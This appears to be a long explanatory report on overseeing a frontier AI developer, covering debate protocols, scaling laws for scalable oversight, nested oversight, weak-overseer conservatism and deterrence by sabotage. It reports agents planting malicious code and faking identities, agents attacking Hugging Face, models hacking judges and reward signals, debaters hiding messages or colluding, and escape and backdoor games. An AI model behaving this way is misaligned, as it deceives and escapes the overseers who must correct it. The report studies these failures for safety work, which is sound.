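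Some checks don't use a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods. The paper warns that if the agents all run on the same model, the 21 methods may amount to "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several base models and adding conventional software that follows fixed rules. Such software doesn't miss the same things a language model does, but it can check only what someone has managed to specify.

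People are still the most independent checkers available. In the AISI incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. But people are slow and expensive, and METR's experience suggests they can't read everything a thousand agents write in a week.

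Choosing a checker is hardest for a developer whose model is far ahead of all others. Only a copy or close relative of that model can match its capabilities, and these are the checkers most likely to share its blind spots. An outside model may have different blind spots but be too weak to recognise the subtlest faults.

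## Does debate need many agents, or only two equal ones?

A developer whose model is far ahead of all others can still have two copies of it debate each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI, decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

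Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. That requires debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues think equality is easy to arrange, since one model can play both sides, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. A developer can therefore have two equal debaters even if no other company or state has a comparable model.

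*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about code might go. One debater writes a large change to a program, and the other, reviewing it, claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function through that input. The reviewer disputes one line of the trace, which calls a software library, and their disagreement comes down to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

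### Finding one false step in a million

Suppose two AIs in a debate, Alice and Bob, disagree about the result of a computation with 1,048,576 steps. The judge can check only one step. Everyone agrees on the starting point, and Alice states her result.

1. Alice also states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, after 524,288 steps.
2. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error. Bob says which half.
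3. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through that half, and Bob chooses again.
4. After 20 choices, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

The judge does very little work, but Bob has to do much more. To choose the half that contains the error, he has to know whether Alice's halfway state is right, and in general he can find out only by running the computation himself. If her state matches his, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it's in the first.

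If Bob, the critic, is a copy of Alice, he can run whatever she can. A weaker Bob can easily miss her errors. Suppose Alice makes one false step and computes correctly from there, and Bob must make 20 correct choices in a row to find it. A single wrong choice leads him to a stretch with no error in it. If he chooses correctly 99% of the time, he reaches the false step in 82% of debates. At 90% he reaches it in only 12%, and if he guesses, in about one in a million. When the debaters are unequal, the critic's ability to locate the error therefore fails first, even though the judge could have recognised the error.

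Irving and colleagues prove a much more general result. With debate, a judge of limited computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, though it might need an astronomically long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Without a debate, a judge shown an answer and an argument for it could settle only questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check.

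The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning both debaters always make the best possible statement. That could take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3 bits. For a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, that is 23 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob uses 20 bits to point to one that he says is wrong. The judge then reads that gate's output and its two inputs. The paper again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it shows that the judge's time need not be the bottleneck but leaves open whether real debaters could write out the gate outputs and find the errors.

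### Arguments that hide their own flaw

Two equally capable debaters can both know that an argument contains an error and still be unable to find it. In the standard example, a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can't say which without factoring the number.

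This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Alice can construct the argument with little effort, but refuting it would take Bob a practically impossible amount. The judge can't take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, honest argument. According to the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments, so they probably aren't limited to cryptography.

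Equal capability does not help here, because the two debaters' tasks are unequal. Researchers have since looked for rules under which an honest debater of limited ability can always win.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has one debater, Alice, write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, looks for a false step and points it out. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, one of the steps must be false, and Bob can see them all. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For example, a person could help train an AI to draft contracts by judging a small, fixed number of sentences per contract.

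Under these rules, an honest debater can win with about as much effort as it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The debaters no longer have to be equal, but the honest one must be able to complete the whole argument and predict how a person would judge each step.

The drawback is that an AI may reach a conclusion in a few steps, but justifying it in human-sized steps would take a vast number of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this justification can easily be too long for the AI to produce. In the software example, the writer would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance.

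### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the method in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, avoids writing everything out. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of his error.

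In a simplified version with ten claims, suppose exactly one is false and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she says "too high" instead, her average gain is again zero. Hiding the flaw from Bob no longer helps her, because she can't find it either.

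Under this method, an honest Alice can lose even when her claim is true. Suppose all ten claims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. Bob could insist that exactly one is false, which would make the conclusion wrong, and his probability for each claim would be off by only 0.1. Alice would have no larger error to expose. She needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If she can't find one, the method rejects her claim. They accept this because it errs on the side of safety. An honest Bob wins on average against a false claim whether or not the argument is stable.

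Bob also needs somewhat more computing power than Alice. The proven bound on this extra computing power grows more than eightfold with each claim added to a step, so the guarantee is practical only if Alice makes only a few claims per step.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the definition of stability in its main theorem. The three researchers who found the error have since worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too fragile or pick one of her claims at random to examine. If he objects and is right, Alice loses.

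Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have a one in fifty chance of picking it, but he could object that the argument is too fragile.

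The debate can go several levels deep, with each paper's correctness depending on other claims. With three levels and a one in four chance at each level, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 300 debates would have a 99% chance of catching it, whereas checking everything could mean examining 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate with a guarantee that holds for every question, rather than on average over many. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

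Their protocol also makes equal capability less important. Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's claims. He doesn't have to know which claims are false or be able to work any of them out himself. So he could in principle be much weaker than Alice, as long as people judge the final claims correctly.

The restriction is that the argument can't be fragile, meaning that a single error could ruin it. Both halves of the million-step computation must be right for the result to be right, so a Bob who picks at random has a one in two chance of choosing the half with the error at each halving, and about a one in a million chance of finding the error overall. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better with fragile arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. For a long mathematical proof or a program that one bug could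 ruin, Bob would still need to do the checking himself.

Sometimes even the second debater is unnecessary. Li and colleagues describe work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in which a single AI proves its answer to a checker. One condition for this to work is that the result would not change if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong.

### A correct verdict can still mislead

All these theorems concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, object that a debater can win honestly and still influence what else the judge comes to believe. In their example, Alice proves in a debate that a bridge is unsafe, but she chooses evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. Her opponent, Bob, has no reason to object, since correcting that impression wouldn't help him win.

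Holland and colleagues study this in a version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgements. At each step, Alice reports a probability, and Bob can object if it is too far from his own estimate. Both numbers come from random samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences. Alice can use that tolerance to send a hidden message by shifting all her reports slightly up or down. A small enough shift hardly affects her chance of winning.

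The information in the message grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. If Alice halves the shift to be safer, she needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount. Long debates, which scalable oversight is supposed to make possible, therefore let her convey more information or use a smaller shift.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object to a steady drift over many steps. A window 100 times as long would reveal a drift a tenth as large, though the judge would have to do more work. This addresses one way of sending a message, but Alice could still choose which true things to say about the bridge.

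The mathematics measures how much information the transcript contains, but a human judge might never notice that information or be swayed by it. The result is therefore better evidence of a gap in the guarantees than of a practical danger. But the gap remains even when the debaters are equal, because the rules reward Bob only for changing the verdict.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Irving and colleagues ran a small test of debate with handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to a false answer in advance.

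The debaters in this test knew more than the judge but didn't reason better. The same was true of several later experiments, in which the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. Researchers often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about hidden texts, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Under consultancy, stronger models made the judges less accurate. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges that could see all the evidence, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

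This weakens the case for debate, because a superhuman AI might have the same information as the judge and only understand it better. Consultancy can also be too easy to beat, because its adviser, unlike a real one, deliberately argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried a more realistic comparison. They had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it did make people more accurate when the model was wrong. Those cases matter most for catching a deceptive AI, but a method that helps only in those cases must not reduce accuracy by as much when the model is right.

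*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for people. Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers combined several people's answers by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

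The improvement is probably real, but 57.6% is only a little better than chance, so a single verdict isn't safe to rely on. The starting point was low because, by design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate helped correct those beliefs.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without any induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. That drop may have been due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

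Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. In their version, one instance of a model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, another says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The comparison is a proposer arguing alone for its own solution. The scores give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

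| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be chance. In both of those pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges in those pairs also checked the solutions much less often once they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. In the other three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and the judge tested the critic's claims. This explanation is tentative because there are only five pairs.

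When Elasky and colleagues also removed the later rounds, so that the critic spoke only once, the judges did just as well. The back-and-forth that the theorems rely on therefore had no measurable benefit in this experiment, perhaps because the judge could see the whole problem and solution and so needed only a hint about where to look.

These experiments mostly use debate to judge finished answers, but the original proposal was to train models with it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found what its title states. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) looks at models that learn from an AI's scores, which can teach them to get high scores without doing the task properly. Carro and colleagues call it the first evidence that training with debate makes this less common. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues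 (2026) in which training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### Which balances does debate need?

Debate depends mainly on the two debaters being about equally capable, as two copies of one model would be. The newer protocols can tolerate a weaker critic if the stronger debater writes out every step or uses a robust argument. A developer might prefer a weaker critic that it trusts more than its best model. It would then have to restrict the debate to those kinds of argument, or accept that the critic will fail to rebut some lies.

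Two copies of a model are equally capable but barely independent. Rewarding one copy for finding the other's errors may make it search harder than an ordinary reviewer would, but it still won't dispute a false claim that both copies believe.

Debate is meant to work even when the judge and debaters are not equally capable, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments it helped only when the critic was better than the judge. The judge still has to be good enough to check the last step and resist persuasion. Having a person judge several debates or join a panel can compensate for random mistakes, but this helps much less if all the judges share a bias that the debaters have learned to exploit. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that oversight by debate succeeds less often as the debaters become stronger relative to the judge.

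Even perfectly matched debaters might collude. They can't both win, so collusion is pointless within the game. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They also warn that a capable debater might hack the system so that both sides win forever. The other debater could win the debate by reporting the hack, but might care more about what the two could gain together than about the score.

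They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. This access might also help two copies of a model coordinate. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and none is known to have alerted a person. Nobody was rewarding them for doing so, as debate would, so the incident shows what copies may do by default but doesn't settle how copies trained as opponents would behave.

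Finally, debate depends on someone wanting to run it honestly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using AI often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer with no opponent to challenge it. Running a second copy takes money and time, and a developer racing its rivals may skip it. A developer with no rivals would have more time, but it could also choose the questions, instruct the judges and ignore any verdict it disliked.

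Debate could help such a developer find out whether its AI's plans would do what it wants. If the developer wanted to seize power, an honest debate about how to do it would make the attempt more likely to succeed. Debate would protect anyone else only if outsiders could put their own questions to the debaters and make the company act on the answers.

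## How quickly does oversight fail as the overseer falls behind?

Debate is one form of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. No such method can work if the overseer understands nothing of what the system does, so it matters how far an overseer can fall behind and still be useful. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this.

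### An overseer against an evader

The researchers treat oversight as a game. An evader tries to get away with something, such as hiding a flaw in a program, and an overseer tries to stop it. Language models play both roles against one another many times. For each kind of game, the results are used to rate every model once as an overseer and once as an evader.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two players matters. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the evader's is *H*, then

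P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

| Evader's lead in points | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Every 400 points the overseer falls behind divides its odds of success by ten. In this model, oversight declines gradually, but it is already poor at a gap of 200 points.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They suggest that a model with too little general ability can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't help it. Above a threshold *g*<sub>1</sub>, skill rises in a straight line with general ability *g*:

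skill = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *α* × (*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>)

*E*<sub>1</sub> is the skill of a model that can't really play, and *α* is the slope. Above a second threshold, *g*<sub>2</sub>, skill levels off again because the model plays as well as the game allows.

This was tested on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so a model that has learned this strategy can't improve any further. Programs written by different language models showed all three stages.

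The slope *α* can affect the overseer's chance of winning as much as the capability gap does. Suppose an overseer and an evader would be evenly matched if they were equally capable, but the evader leads by 400 points in general ability. If *α* is 0.5 for both, that lead is worth 200 points in the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If *α* is 2 for both, the lead is worth 800 points, and the overseer wins 1% of the time.

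Parity stops mattering on the upper plateau, because an overseer that already plays perfectly loses nothing when the evader becomes more capable. Few oversight tasks are likely to be simple enough for perfect play, although checking a formal proof may come close.

### What happened in four games

Engels and colleagues then had up to 14 models play four games that resemble real oversight.

In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify one hidden enemy, who eliminates a player each night. Everyone votes by day on whom to remove. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and both debaters count as evaders. The debaters argue for three rounds about questions from standard datasets, and the judge can't look up the source text.

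In Backdoor Code, the evader alters a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer on one input that the evader chooses. The overseer reads the program without its code comments and decides whether someone has tampered with it. In Wargames, the evader plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the monitor that has to contain it. Each player submits five actions a month for five simulated months, and another model narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

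| Game | Evader's skill as general ability rises | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Roughly constant | Rises | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises more slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Roughly constant | Rises | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is a gap in general ability. The success rates assume that the developer also uses nested oversight, a method that adds intermediate overseers, and chooses the best number of them.

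Debate's rate of 51.7% is far higher than the rates in the other games but barely better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win, so a rate of about 10% reflects some skill.

The slopes are more encouraging, because general ability helped the overseer more than the evader in three of the four games. Oversight in those games would therefore improve if both sides advanced together. Backdoor Code was the exception, but stronger evaders did better there because more of their backdoors worked, not because their working backdoors were harder to detect. Even the strongest evaders didn't succeed much more than half the time against the weakest overseers.

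These results are a weak guide to current systems. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap was 274 points. The success rates at 400 points are extrapolations that assume the fitted lines stay straight beyond the observed data.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. People often find the backdoors obvious, whereas a real attack might involve several files that each look harmless. Describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than escaping. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and a model with its own reasons might deceive better or worse.

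Newer models may be harder to oversee for other reasons. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI's testers monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Climbing a ladder of models

If an overseer is too far behind the model a developer wants to use, the developer could try nested oversight, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one. If that model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the model the developer wants to use. Each overseer then faces a smaller capability gap, but every step has to succeed.

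Suppose that skill rises equally fast for overseers and evaders, with a slope of 1. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability and *A* the number of points by which the task favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. With *n* equal steps, the formula of Engels and colleagues becomes

P(every step succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*D*/*n* − *A*)/400</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

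| Steps | Task favours neither side | Task favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

When the task favours neither side, halving the gap with an intermediate model raises the chance of success at each step from 9% to 24%. But the developer then has to succeed at both steps, so the overall chance falls to about 6% (0.24 × 0.24). Engels and colleagues prove that intermediate models never help in this case if the slopes are equal.

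An advantage of 400 points means an overseer would beat an equally capable evader ten times out of eleven. This advantage cancels the 400-point gap, so a single step succeeds half the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Beyond two steps, the overall success rate falls, because each added step is another chance to fail. If the task favours the overseer very heavily, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the total gap.

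Nested oversight helps more when the gap is wide. With the same 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time across a gap of 800 points and about 1% of the time across 1,200. Splitting the 800 points into four steps of 200 raises the success rate to 33%, but requires models at 200, 400 and 600 points above the first overseer. If a new training method takes the developer straight from 200 to 800, the second step has to cover 600 points. That step succeeds 24% of the time, which lowers the success rate for the whole sequence to 18%.

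Nested oversight depends on neighbouring models being similarly capable, and a sudden jump in capability leaves a gap between them. The developer might be able to fill that gap afterwards, for example by using the new method with less computing power to train a weaker model, but it would have to pay for models it doesn't plan to sell.

The neighbouring models can all belong to one company, so a developer far ahead of its rivals could still use nested oversight if it had reached its lead gradually and kept its earlier models. Outsiders would find it harder to check that company's best model, because their own models might be several steps below it.

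Even the favourable figures are too low for a system that could do great harm. To succeed 99% of the time in one step across a 400-point gap, the overseer would need an advantage of about 1,200 points. The developer also has to repeat the process as its models improve. Engels and colleagues point out that if each round carries a fixed risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls exponentially. With a 10% risk and a round every six months, that chance halves in about 3.3 years.

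The formula may also overestimate the chance that oversight succeeds at every step, because it multiplies the chances as if the steps were independent. A model that hides a flaw and passes becomes the overseer at the next step, where it may have a reason to let a similar model through. Even if the overseer catches a dishonest model, the developer still needs an honest one of the same strength before moving to the next step.

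A similar problem arises when AI helps build the tools for overseeing AI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that Google DeepMind's models lack the stealth to cause severe harm inside the company. The argument depends on people overseeing these models at least as well as they oversee human employees. The review objects that people probably can't review more work just because AI produces more of it. It also warns of a circular dependence if AI helps write the monitors and logging systems that later check AI. A flaw in one model could then weaken the oversight of every later one.

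### Is it the gap or the overseer that matters?

In Debate and Wargames, the evader's skill hardly changed as models became more capable. Oversight success in both depended mostly on how good the overseer was, and much less on how far ahead the evader was. If that were true in general, an overseer could fall further behind without doing worse.

There is good evidence that wrong answers are harder to catch when they come from stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check answers from 15 models. In all three subject areas tested, nearly every checker rejected a far smaller share of wrong answers when they came from stronger models. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. A strong model that overlooks a case early tends to reason consistently from there, so its wrong answer looks correct.

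But a checker can also fail badly when it is stronger than the model it checks. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them whenever an AI judge, which didn't see the correct answers, accepted their solutions. In most of the 12 pairings, the judge was larger than the model being trained, by a factor of up to 16.

The models learned to convince the judge without learning more mathematics. In one pairing, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. Later in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. One solution the best judge accepted was right at every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

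Wang wanted to know whether the gap between model and judge determines how soon the model fools the judge, as work by Kenton and colleagues (2026) suggests. In one pairing, the judge was about six times as large as the model, and in another, about five times as large. If the gap determined the timing, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but its model fooled it 3.5 times sooner. The second judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and better judges generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers.

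Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and the models were tiny by current standards. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, so the study is little evidence about overseers that have fallen behind. It does show that a more capable judge can still fail when training rewards a model for every mistake its judge makes. Giving the judge an opposing debater may help, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that this kept the judge robust throughout training.

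Some overseers fail because they don't know what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on a task where the warning sign was a simple mismatch of types, which a 20-line program could detect every time. The models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while guessing would give 50%. When the researchers told the models what to compare, they scored close to 100%. More capable models weren't detectably better, but with only nine models the study could reliably detect only a large effect. A developer can fix this kind of failure without a stronger overseer if someone knows what the warning sign is, though perhaps nobody would know if the evader were much more capable.

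Checking work may take less ability than producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This suggests that a checker may not have to be as capable as the model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. If 80% of a model's steps are right, a checker that approves everything will judge 80% of them correctly. One that approves every right step and catches only a tenth of the wrong ones will score 82% and so appear better at checking than at solving. For oversight, the share of wrong steps that the checker catches matters more than its overall accuracy.

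The best method may also depend on how weak the overseer is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step and show the judge the result. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this procedure than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The study suggests that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed answer than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But a weak judge would also be least able to notice if the two AIs agreed on a lie.

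### Weak overseers as a brake

Weak overseers may be able to limit harm even if they can't reliably tell good work from bad. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use them to make a stronger system more cautious. The system proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of the options is always a safe default, such as doing very little. Each overseer scores every option, and the method adds up how far those scores differ from the scores for the default. It then picks the option with the highest value of

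usefulness − *λ* × total difference

The number *λ* sets the level of caution and changes after each action. Suppose the developer will tolerate harm in 5% of cases. After a harmful action, *λ* rises by 0.95 of a fixed amount, and after a harmless one it falls by 0.05 of that amount. Nineteen harmless actions therefore undo the effect of one harmful action, which keeps the rate of harm near 5%.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, using different amounts of effort, and the least thorough was the safe default. Half the time, on average, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution alongside four randomly chosen files from the project.

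| Rule for choosing a solution | Chosen solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 25% harm | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Target of 5% harm | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |

The weak overseers kept harm at the target, but the system lost much of its performance. With a 5% target, the developer solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always using the default. The loss can be smaller on other tasks. In a text-based adventure game, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of moves, and the system earned about as much reward as it did without oversight.

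The guarantee comes mostly from learning afterwards which actions did harm. If the overseers get worse at telling harmful actions from the default, *λ* has to rise further, and the system falls back on the default more often. As the overseers fall behind, the method tends to become useless before it becomes unsafe, which is a much better failure than approving hidden flaws.

That holds only while the overseers score harmful actions at least slightly differently from the default. If they see no difference, the total difference is zero and raising *λ* has no effect. The developer also has to find out about the harm. In the experiment, the researchers knew which solutions contained a planted flaw, but a far more capable system might hide the damage as well as the flaw. Overman and Bayati add that the method controls a long-run average, so it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. *λ* rises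 only after something has gone wrong, and nobody could raise it after a successful takeover.

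## Can rival states and companies hold back a front-runner?

When a company's own overseers can't keep up with its best model, outsiders may still be able to restrain it. A rival state could sabotage the project, other people could defend themselves with their own AI, and independent inspectors could examine what the company does. Some of these checks need AI as good as the front-runner's, while others mainly need access or military strength.

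### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way for rival states to hold each other back, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

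Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and defend it against critics. It goes roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, so its rivals will treat such a project as a threat to their survival.
2. The rivals can see when the project becomes dangerous. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.
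3. The rivals can disable the project. Its data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, its chips come through fragile supply chains, and security at most labs is lax.
4. They can act in time, and the state running the project knows it. That state then has a reason to hold back or to choose a less threatening way of developing AI.

The sabotage would escalate if the state carried on, perhaps from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

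None of these steps requires the rivals to have equally good AI. The rivals need spies who can see the project, weapons that can reach it, and enough military strength to survive the response. Even a state with a weak AI industry might have all three. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

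The rivals do have to act before the project succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point by comparing the race to AGI with a nuclear stand-off. In a stand-off, the smallest prize *V* that would make a first strike worthwhile is

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

*I* is the cost of the strike, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize has to be worth 102 to justify a strike when *π* is 50%, and 910 when *π* is 10%. A secure ability to retaliate therefore makes attacking very unattractive. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to AGI has no such ability, because a state that gets there first with an aligned system will dominate its rivals in every domain.

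That assumption is open to doubt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites James Fearon as arguing that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a state that lost the race could still deter an attack and would have less reason to sabotage the leader.

### Can rivals see the danger in time?

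AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could reliably tell how close the other was to superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than competing American models. Development is also spread across many labs and sites, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond.

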